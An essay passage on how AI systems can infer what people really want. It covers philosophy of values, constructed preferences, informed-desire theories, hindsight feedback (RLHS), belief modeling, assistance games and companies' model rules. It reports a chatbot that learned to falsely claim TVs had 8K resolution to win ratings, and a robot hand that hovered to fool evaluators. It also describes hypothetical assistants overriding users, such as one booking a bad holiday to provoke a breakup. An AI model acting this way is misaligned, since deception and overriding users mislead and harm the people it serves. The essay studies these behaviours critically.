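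Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, objected that this leaves out ideals people have absorbed. In his example, a 12-year-old girl sees older teenagers in crop tops and giant sweatpants and becomes deeply enthusiastic about dressing that way. The yearning is her own even though she got the idea from others. Wentworth agreed that if the style itself appeals to her, it is part of her values, wherever it came from. But if she is only anxious about fitting in, or longs to be liked, then she values being liked and the clothes are a means to it.

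The lawyer could apply this test to her ambition to become a partner. Learning it at a firm where everyone competes for partnership doesn't make it any less hers. The test is whether a partner's work appeals to her when she pictures it, or only her colleagues' reaction to the news.

Other readers thought yearning was the wrong test. One reader considers helping sick friends an important value but feels only annoyance at the thought of driving groceries over to them. Wentworth could answer that the errand is a means to the friend's recovery, but people also keep promises they don't yearn to keep. Another reader complained that the essay defines one category by how a value feels and the other by where it came from, which is like dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix.

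The sharpest exchange was about a sadist who loves torturing animals, although everyone has taught him that it is wrong. By Wentworth's definitions, torture is among his values and kindness is only Goodness, so he should apparently torture as many animals as he can over his lifetime. Wentworth replied that the sadist might hold back to keep his friends, but otherwise accepted the conclusion. He wrote that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do a lot of it according to their own values. He thinks people resist this mainly because they want their own values to be the universally correct ones. He told another reader that he would wish luck to someone bent on harming others in fulfilling his values, and would also try to stop him.

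The objection is serious against any advice that people should follow their values. It is much weaker against the claim about what the sadist wants, since he may be describing himself accurately when he says he wants to hurt animals, and that wouldn't oblige anyone to help him.

A reluctant sadist is a harder case for the theory. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post imagined someone who enjoys hurting people but avoids it because he doesn't endorse it. The reply was that he might attribute the pleasure to his wiring and conclude that he doesn't value cruelty after all. The same pleasure can therefore reveal a value in one sadist but not in another, and the theory has no exact criterion for telling the two cases apart.

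Heroin addiction shows the same gap. In the discussion of his 2025 essay, Wentworth says that drugs can overwrite people's values. People usually want to avoid this beforehand, but afterwards they have no particular reason of their own to undo it. That suggests the addict now values heroin, and that his wish to quit may be left over from his old values or learned from others. The explaining-away argument suggests the opposite.

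The reader who compared the two men thought the answer depends on what people *want to want*. Both men believe they want to lose their desire, but only the addict is right. This matches most people's intuitions, but the reader offered it only as a hint. It still needs a standard for when a belief about what one wants to want is true, which is the original question applied to a different want.

### Answers built on the spot

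Perhaps people often have no existing preference to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments they published in 1971, people chose between pairs of bets and also put a price on each bet. One bet might offer a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and the other an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one.

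Later experiments found similar effects with everyday goods. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said what they would sell it for. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, but the typical valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. In another study, workers picked a snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier.

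These answers are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which of them is wrong. Nothing about the mug makes $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) makes the same point about the bets. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations, and neither obviously reveals what a person truly prefers.

Byrnes raised a related doubt about Wentworth and Lorell's theory. He agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he objects to describing this as *learning about* their values. That would imply that their beliefs are gradually converging on something, and he doesn't think they are. If someone gives up a grand teenage ideal at 30, their values may simply have changed.

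Wentworth replied that he and Lorell claim only that the brain works as if there were values to learn about. He compared it to a program that treats its input as coming from a simple computer simulation when it really comes from a webcam. The program would keep calculating the positions of objects that don't exist. He said the next question is whether human values are real in a way those objects aren't. This concedes a lot, because if they aren't, a person could follow the method perfectly and still have no fact to be right about.

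The constructed view suits some wants better than others. The addict may beg for heroin in the evening and for a place in a clinic the next morning, so his answer depends heavily on when someone asks. The other man's attraction has lasted for years, however the question is phrased, so he can hardly be forming it only when asked. Most of the experiments involve things people have had little reason to form a view about, such as the exact price of a mug. The lawyer has wanted to succeed for a long time, and that want is probably stable. But she may never have settled how many evenings with her sister she would give up for success, and when she says her career matters "more than anything else", she is answering that question too.

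### What a better-informed self would want

Another possible standard is what the person would want if she knew more. Peter Railton gives the best-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill but doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Lonnie wants a glass of milk, which is hard to digest and would make him feel worse. If he knew the facts, he would want clear liquids instead.

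Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. This turns A into A+, who then says what she would want the ordinary A to want. Railton doesn't ask what A+ would want for herself, because that could be irrelevant to the ordinary A. With unlimited knowledge, the lawyer might want to spend her days on a mathematical problem that she can't at present understand. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that on this account, natural facts determine what is good for A, regardless of anyone's opinion. A can therefore be wrong about what is good for her.

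The addict's better-informed self would know vividly what ten more years of heroin would be like, and would almost certainly want him to quit. The other man is a harder case. He may be ashamed because he believes the attraction will fade if he ignores it, or that no such couple is ever happy. Full information would correct those beliefs. But if he condemns the desire for its own sake, no fact contradicts him, and his informed self might go on condemning it. Railton thinks people's reasons for acting depend on their ends, so he can't say that reason alone would change the man's mind.

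David Sobel accepts that people's actual wants can mislead them. His *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. But in the earlier *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he calls the fully informed standard "unworkable". To advise the lawyer, A+ would have to compare whole lives, and someone may have to live a life to know some of what makes it good or bad.

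The writer Gwern sets out the steps of Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If A+ doesn't live each life, she lacks information. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she no longer experiences them as the lawyer would. Someone who remembers twenty years as a public defender won't feel what an ambitious young associate feels on making partner. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each from the inside, but her verdicts may conflict, and she has no way to know which to trust.

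Gwern objects that this requires a judge who never makes a mistake, which no theory of the good life could supply. He also reports Stephen Campbell's reply, which is to compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream flavours. A reader added that some lives may not be comparable, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. These replies work well when one life is clearly better, as is probably true in the addict's case. They help less with the choice between partnership and the public defender's office, where a rough ranking might well produce a tie.

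The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should consult what a person would want if she were better informed. People check the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch *made* it three o'clock by showing three, its battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving a person's knowledge before asking what she wants makes sense if her answer is evidence of something independent of her wants. But if wanting a thing is what makes it good for her, it is unclear why her informed wants should count for more than her actual ones.

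Considered judgement is similar to Railton's standard but less demanding. It covers only the life the lawyer has lived, so it is easier to apply and less vulnerable to Sobel's objection. But she can also learn less from it. At 41, knowing what she had lost by declining the invitations, she could say whether she was glad to have become a partner, but she couldn't say from experience whether another life would have suited her better.

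### Taking people at their word

Many economists use something like Railton's standard when they advise governments. They treat a choice as a mistake if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes there is a rational agent inside each human being, whose true preferences would show if the errors were removed. They see no psychological evidence that such preferences exist.

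Their main example is Joe, who buys cream cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. So correcting Joe's errors may not reveal a preference for either one.

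The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that Joe prefers fruit, because he generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Infante and colleagues reply that regret depends on the setting too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might feel just as much regret at the counter if he found he had brought only enough money for fruit. Asking Joe which of these is his real self doesn't help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

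This is a problem for considered judgement as well. The lawyer might be glad she made partner if someone asked her in the office, but sorry if they asked at her sister's wedding. The standard gives a clear result only when her answer is much the same across settings.

A more recent paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that economists can do without the inner agent by using *structural rationality*, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. This would justify saying that something is wrong with Joe's choices. But he could become consistent by always choosing fruit or by always choosing cake, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

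If there is no inner agent to appeal to, one response is to accept what people say and choose without correcting it. Sugden favours judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. Thoma (2020) discusses a related attraction of letting people judge their own interests, namely humility about what outsiders can know.

That humility protects the man in the disapproving town from neighbours who might tell him that his better-informed self would never want a man, because on this view they have no authority to say so. But he says he wants to be rid of his attraction, and they would gladly take him at his word. The addict's word is little help, because it changes between evening and morning. Infante and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to model drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit as having a far-sighted system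 at odds with an impulsive one, but they object to extending that model to everyone who buys a cake.

### When parts of a person disagree

A person can have conflicting wants without being mistaken about them. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mostly on the ideas of the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some procedure that turns the parts' goals into actions. "What she wants" could then mean what each part wants, what the procedure produces, or what a better procedure would produce.

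Different ways of combining a person's conflicting wants can give different answers, even when she knows everything relevant. Suppose a lawyer is deciding whether to take a job in Singapore. Her ambition gives going a score of +5, while her attachment to her sister and her love of her home city each give it −2. If she adds up the scores, the total is +1 and she should go. If she counts each motive equally, she should stay, by two to one. She has no false beliefs about Singapore, and neither option is better by all three motives. She could say on Monday that she wants to go and on Friday that she wants to stay without being mistaken either time. She would be mistaken if she said that no part of her wanted to stay.

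Kulveit's essay describes how an AI could go wrong by favouring either a person's request or the different parts of that person. A user asks for help to be more productive, and the assistant makes her stop caring about her friends, family and hobbies. This satisfies her request at the expense of the parts of her that never made it. Another user asks for somewhere nice to go on holiday with his partner. The assistant simulates years of his reflections, concludes that he really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to start a quarrel. Even if the assistant is right about some of his wishes, it has overridden his own way of deciding between them. Asking people which of their parts they want to win may only move the conflict up a level, where there could again be several stable answers.

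Seen this way, the addict has two sincere desires and misreports neither. There are excellent reasons to side with his wish to quit, such as the risk of an overdose, but they concern his welfare and don't show that his craving is a false belief. The other man may also have two desires, for a partner and for his place in the town. If so, he is wrong about himself if he denies wanting a partner, but his statement may be sad but accurate if he admits wanting one and says he would still rather keep his place.

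### Mistakes on every view

When someone wants one thing only as a means to another, and it doesn't lead there, she is mistaken under any of these theories, whether she discovered the further want, absorbed it from her colleagues or made it up a minute ago. Lonnie wanted milk because he thought it would make him feel better, and it wouldn't have. Infante and colleagues, who are as suspicious of hidden preferences as anyone here, accept that it is reasonable to call it a mistake when confusing tariffs lead some households to pay more than they need to for the same energy.

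The same goes for predictions of feelings, which people's later reports can contradict, and for explanations of past choices, as when people explained why they had chosen faces they hadn't actually chosen. Some claims about the lawyer need only ordinary evidence, while others also need a theory that reasonable people reject.

| Claim about the lawyer | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|
| She will be less happy as a partner than she expects | Reports of her mood once she is a partner |
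| Late nights do little for her chances of promotion | Facts about whom the firm promotes |
| She chose law mainly for her father's approval | Evidence about what influenced her, which may be hard to get |
| She wants to live near her sister, though she sincerely denies it | A theory on which desires exist before people recognise them |
| Her ambition is her firm's and not her own | A theory of when a taught ideal becomes a person's own |
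| She gives work too much weight and friends too little | A theory of whose weighting has authority, and in which setting |

Ana's case relies on more theory than it seemed to, because using her considered judgement as the standard means assuming that there is a settled answer to how much her work and her friends each matter to her. Someone who thinks people construct such answers on the spot could deny that there is one. But if Ana expects to be content with almost no time for her friends, when she would actually be lonely, she is mistaken on any of these views.

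## How can an AI learn from people's statements without taking them at face value?

When Ana says that her business matters far more to her than her friends, an assistant can treat this as a doctor treats a patient's account of a pain. The doctor takes the account seriously without assuming that the patient has found the cause. For the assistant, this means asking how likely Ana would be to say such a thing if it were true, and how likely if it weren't:

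P(values | statement) ∝ P(statement | values, beliefs) × P(values)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(values) is the probability the assistant gave to a set of values before Ana spoke. The middle term is the probability that someone with those values, and with Ana's beliefs about herself and the world, would say what she said. The assistant multiplies the two for every possible set of values, then scales the results so that they add to one. Taking Ana's statement at face value means assuming that nobody with different values would have said the same thing.

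### How far to trust Ana

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Under H1, Ana's stated weights of 0.9 for work and 0.1 for friends are right. Under H2, the right weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The assistant starts with even odds and assumes that Ana would state the weights she did with probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.6 under H2. Multiplying each probability by one half gives 0.45 and 0.30, so H1 is now 0.45/0.75, or 60%, likely.

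Averaged over the two possibilities, the weight is 0.66 for work and 0.34 for friends, so the plan with the highest expected value has 31.6 hours of work.

| Plan | Value if Ana is right | Value if she is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust her fully (39.5 hours of work) | 5.73 | 2.38 | 4.39 |
| Treat her statement as evidence (31.6 hours) | 5.35 | 3.71 | 4.70 |
| Assume she is wrong (6.2 hours) | 2.82 | 4.82 | 3.62 |

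The middle plan is about 1.3 points better than full trust if Ana is wrong and only 0.4 points worse if she is right. Hedging loses little in the second case because the last few hours of work add little, even by her own weights.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6 probability that Ana would say this mistakenly. If she had spent years living both ways, that probability would be much lower. At 0.1, H1 becomes 90% likely and the best plan has 38.6 hours of work. For the same reason, an assistant can take the lawyer's word about the aisle seat.

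A developer couldn't learn the 0.6 just by watching Ana. It is an assumption about how her words relate to her wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't get this kind of assumption from behaviour alone. A developer could estimate it from people who once made similar statements and later said whether they were glad. That would make considered judgement the standard, which some philosophers would reject.

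An AI can learn more from a trial than from hearing the statement again, since a sincerely mistaken person gives the same answer every time. Suppose Ana spends a fortnight with her time split equally, and the chance that it goes well is 0.3 under H1 and 0.8 under H2. If it goes well, the probability of H1 drops to 36% and the best plan has about 21 hours of work. If it goes badly, the probability rises to 84% and the best plan has about 38 hours. During the fortnight she loses 0.22 points a week compared with the 31.6-hour plan, but the better information improves every later week by 0.16 points on average, which makes up the loss in about three weeks.

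### Feedback after the consequences

Researchers have also tried to get better statements from people. One way is to use *hindsight feedback*, in which people judge an AI's help after the consequences of that help are known or simulated. *RLHS* tests feedback based on simulated consequences.

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how much she will like the product, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by raising her hopes. *RLHS* has a language model simulate what happens after the purchase and collects the rating after that. The simulation doesn't use what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot gains nothing from false promises, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

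In the main experiment, a simulated user chose among three products and had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the specifications. The user's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for a product that met it, depending on the price. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and supplied the ratings. These are the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B:

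| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did, which pleased its users very much. It learned to admit the truth when the ratings came after the simulated purchase. Even the weaker simulator removed most of the problem.

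The researchers then gave 200 people similar shopping tasks, using Llama-3-8B chatbots trained in the two ways. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers who chose to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

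Of the language model experiments described so far, this one comes closest to the lawyer's five stars, because people were equally pleased with advice that differed greatly in how well it served them. But the researchers had told participants what to want, so nobody could discover, for example, that 8K resolution makes no visible difference from the sofa. The experiment shows that hindsight can correct false beliefs about products, but it doesn't test whether hindsight can correct people's false beliefs about what they want.

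Hindsight would help Ana if her mistake is in what she predicts. If she expects to be content with half an hour a week for her friends, a simulation that shows her eating alone every night might change her rating. But if she already pictures the lonely evenings accurately and gives them too little weight, the simulation won't lower her rating.

*RLHS* removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead Ana, but the simulation may still be wrong. A language model trained on many memoirs by contented founders might simulate a contented founder, whether or not Ana would be one. The simulated evening is also only a description, so Ana would have to imagine how it feels, and her rating would still be a forecast with the usual errors.

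Important consequences may also come later than the feedback. *RLHS* includes a theorem that limits the resulting error. Suppose each month counts for γ times as much as the month before, where γ is between 0 and 1, and the evaluator sees N months of consequences. The estimated difference between two ways of behaving can then be wrong by at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.99, this limit is still 88% after a year of hindsight and 43% after seven years.

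Even after seeing the real consequences, the lawyer can give feedback only on the life they chose. The shopping study had the same limit, since people who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products they had turned down.

### Correcting for what the person believed

If someone gives positive feedback because of a false belief, a developer who knows about the belief can interpret the feedback as a response to what the person thought happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes just hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators watching a video thought it had succeeded. Ordinary training rewards the hovering. A developer who knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can instead treat their praise as evidence that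 they value grasping.

The method describes events by their features. Suppose the lawyer's rating of a month is *a* times her career progress plus *b* times her closeness to friends, as she perceives them. She gives 8 points to a month in which she thinks she gained two units of progress and one of closeness, and 7 to a month in which she thinks the amounts were reversed. Then 2a + b = 8 and a + 2b = 7, so a = 3 and b = 2. If the assistant knows that her friends were drifting away during the first month, and that her closeness to them actually fell by one unit, it can use her own weights to calculate that the month was worth 4 points to her.

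This works only if the balance of progress and closeness varies enough from month to month. If she thinks every month brought twice as much progress as closeness, her ratings can't show how much each matters. An assistant that fills every month with work will therefore never collect the ratings it needs. The paper proves more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

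People's beliefs about the AI also affect their feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may send a car that drives poorly over the edge. In the paper's human study, using simple prompts to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The lawyer might similarly approve a punishing schedule because she trusts her assistant to notice when she has had enough. If it can't, her approval doesn't show that she would want the schedule without that safeguard.

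Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from such an error. Under simplifying assumptions, if the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward. With γ = 0.99, however, that limit is a hundred times the original error.

The developer has to know what people believe, and usually doesn't. *Modeling Human Beliefs* suggests using the internal representations of large language models to build a belief model broad enough to include the true one, but this is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. The theory also assumes that evaluators apply their own values correctly once they have formed a belief about what happened, so the method would reproduce Ana's mistake. The paper mentions that people may not have full access to their values, but sets this problem aside to keep the mathematics manageable.

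### Staying uncertain about the goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an AI should never treat its goal as settled. In their *assistance games*, a person and an AI both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The AI has to learn it from what the person says and does, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

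Suppose that Ana splits her time equally and her assistant is still 60% sure that her statement is right. It considers moving her to 39.5 hours of work, which would improve her life by about 1.25 points under H1 and worsen it by about 2.1 under H2. Acting without asking would therefore make her life worse by 0.09 points on average. If she would approve the move only when it was good for her, asking first would improve her life by 0.75 points on average, because she would reject the move under H2. An AI that is unsure of the goal therefore has a good reason to let a person who knows it decide.

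But Ana would approve the move in both cases, so asking her changes nothing and the average is again −0.09. If she would catch her mistake half the time, asking would be worth about 0.33. The value of asking depends on how much she knows that the assistant doesn't.

That makes deference fragile, because if the assistant became sure that Ana was wrong and that her answers carried no information, it would expect to do better by overruling her. A developer who wants it to keep asking has to give it another reason to. The assistant also has to make some assumption about how Ana's words and actions depend on what she wants, and a wrong assumption can make it confident of the wrong goal.

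### Asking what a goal is for

An assistant can also ask people what lies behind a stated goal. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that inferring rewards from behaviour treats people as black boxes and produces a formula that nobody can inspect, so they interview people instead.

They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Being open is just a practical requirement, but the quiet serves something she cares about.

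A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed participants. When a participant offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing it was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. It then checked that the answers weren't only means to something else and wrote them on a short "values card", which the participant could edit.

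The lawyer might first say that she wants "career success". Asked about a day at work that she was proud of, she might describe a frightened client who left the room calmer, and say that she always watches for the moment when someone realises she is on their side. A partnership is one way to have more of these moments, but a job at the public defender's office might offer even more. The interview would have separated her goal from a means to it, a distinction that Marklund and colleagues showed a reward model can miss.

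Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. Participants discussed how ChatGPT should respond to one of three difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. About 89% felt well represented by the process.

Participants also read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a network, so that support for one value could also count towards a value that people thought wiser. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often described by women who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is encouraging, since people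 who have lived through a choice know things that others don't, but it is a single example.

People's approval of their cards is weak evidence that the cards are accurate. Participants in choice-blindness studies endorsed explanations that could not have been true. The interviewer may attribute views to people that they don't hold, and GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's bias. They also asked people how an AI should advise a stranger, which may be easier to answer well than how to live their own lives. They had not yet trained a model on the results or followed up with anyone to see whether the interview led to better decisions.

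### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets rules for how its models should treat users, lists misaligned goals among the main risks. One example is an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. A rule against misunderstanding doesn't protect the lawyer, because her assistant has understood her perfectly.

Other rules come closer to the lawyer's problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists a section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025. It discourages behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and users can't switch it off. An assistant that turns down every invitation for seven years might well break this rule, although it seems meant for lonely chatbot users. In September 2025, OpenAI had told agents to stay within the tasks their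 users had agreed to and to prefer reversible actions. An August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which would help if the lawyer wrongly assumed that late nights lead to promotion.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit her. Avoiding sycophancy is a default that users can override. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue independently, because if models chose which instructions to obey on that basis, the company would become a judge of morality on a vast scale. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

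Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. It says Claude should weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate request, while respecting her right to decide matters within her own life. Claude should also avoid flattery and encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This last standard is close to considered judgement, but Claude has to guess what the user would say, since she hasn't yet had the chance to reflect.

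Both companies reject flattery and value autonomy, but neither approach settles what an assistant should do when a user is calmly and sincerely wrong about herself. The documents also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules, partly because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson.

### A mode for long-term well-being

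Anderson and colleagues argued in August 2026 that rules about tone aren't enough, because models still learn mainly from immediate approval. They want every provider to offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks them through with the user, or a "coach" that challenges the user when it matters.

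For example, a user might keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship. A developer who scores one reply at a time won't notice this.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could help. The first takes the fewest resources and rewards the AI for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging someone to see another person's point of view. The second takes more resources and uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by what happened afterwards, using follow-up questions days or weeks later. Researchers would have to check that each signal predicts outcomes that matter. This is a position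 paper, so it doesn't test whether its proposal would work.

The lawyer's case shows how much depends on which outcome is measured. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret and progress towards goals, and she would score well on both because she met her goal and doesn't regret it. The PERMA Profiler, a broader questionnaire they also mention, might do better. It asks about relationships separately from accomplishment, so her loneliness would at least show up.

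She might also never turn the mode on. Someone who is sure that her career comes first has little reason to ask for a coach, so an optional mode could miss many of the people it would help most.

### Who should decide?

Many people would object to an assistant that second-guesses its user, however good its reasons. Suppose Ana's assistant calculates that 31.6 hours of work is the best plan and gives her that without telling her, although she asked for something else. She can't correct a decision she doesn't know about. If she finds out, she may start exaggerating to get her way, which would make her future statements worse evidence.

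Acting as if Ana is mistaken about what she wants could be paternalistic. The assistant may be wrong, and at 60% confidence in her statement, a plan that assumes she is mistaken has a lower expected value than one that obeys her. Even if the assistant is right, Ana may reasonably care about running her own life as well as about how it turns out. A company's odd ideas about happiness could also do more harm than a friend's, because they could reach everyone who uses its assistant. The company might also find it convenient to believe that using its product is good for its users.

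Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode, see brief reasons whenever the assistant disagrees, and be able to overrule it or turn it off. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people. But any assistant influences its user, and one that silently declines invitations for seven years shapes the lawyer's life more than one that sometimes asks whether to decline them.

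An assistant can act on its doubts without taking over by asking before it does something that her statement seems to permit but that she may not have thought about. She can answer "You've missed the last four dinners with Maya. Should I keep declining?" in a few seconds. The wording matters, since she might reply differently to a question about protecting her evenings for work. The assistant should also avoid asking too often, because heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it.

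The assistant can *inform* her, for example by pointing out that most of the firm's recent partners didn't work later than their colleagues, if that is true, or by showing her what she predicted at 34. When she is wrong about a means or a prediction, this is the least controversial kind of help because it doesn't try to change her goals. The assistant should also include facts that support her plan, since a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

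An AI can *prefer reversible trials*. The lawyer can try a month of free evenings without committing to anything, whereas moving to Singapore is harder to undo. When she can't decide about an invitation, the assistant can ask the host for more time instead of declining. But some good things, such as having a child or starting a business, require a commitment, so she would miss them by keeping every option open. She can also learn little about them from a trial.

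Finally, it can *leave the decision with her*. If Ana has heard the doubts, tried the fortnight or refused it, and still wants 39.5 hours of work, the assistant should arrange them. When it thinks she is 60% likely to be right, her plan is only 0.3 points worse in expectation than the assistant's own choice. If it were 90% sure she was wrong, the expected loss would be 1.9 points, and deferring would be much harder to defend by results alone. But that confidence would still depend on an assumption about how often people like Ana are mistaken, and the case for overruling her would fail if the assumption were wrong.
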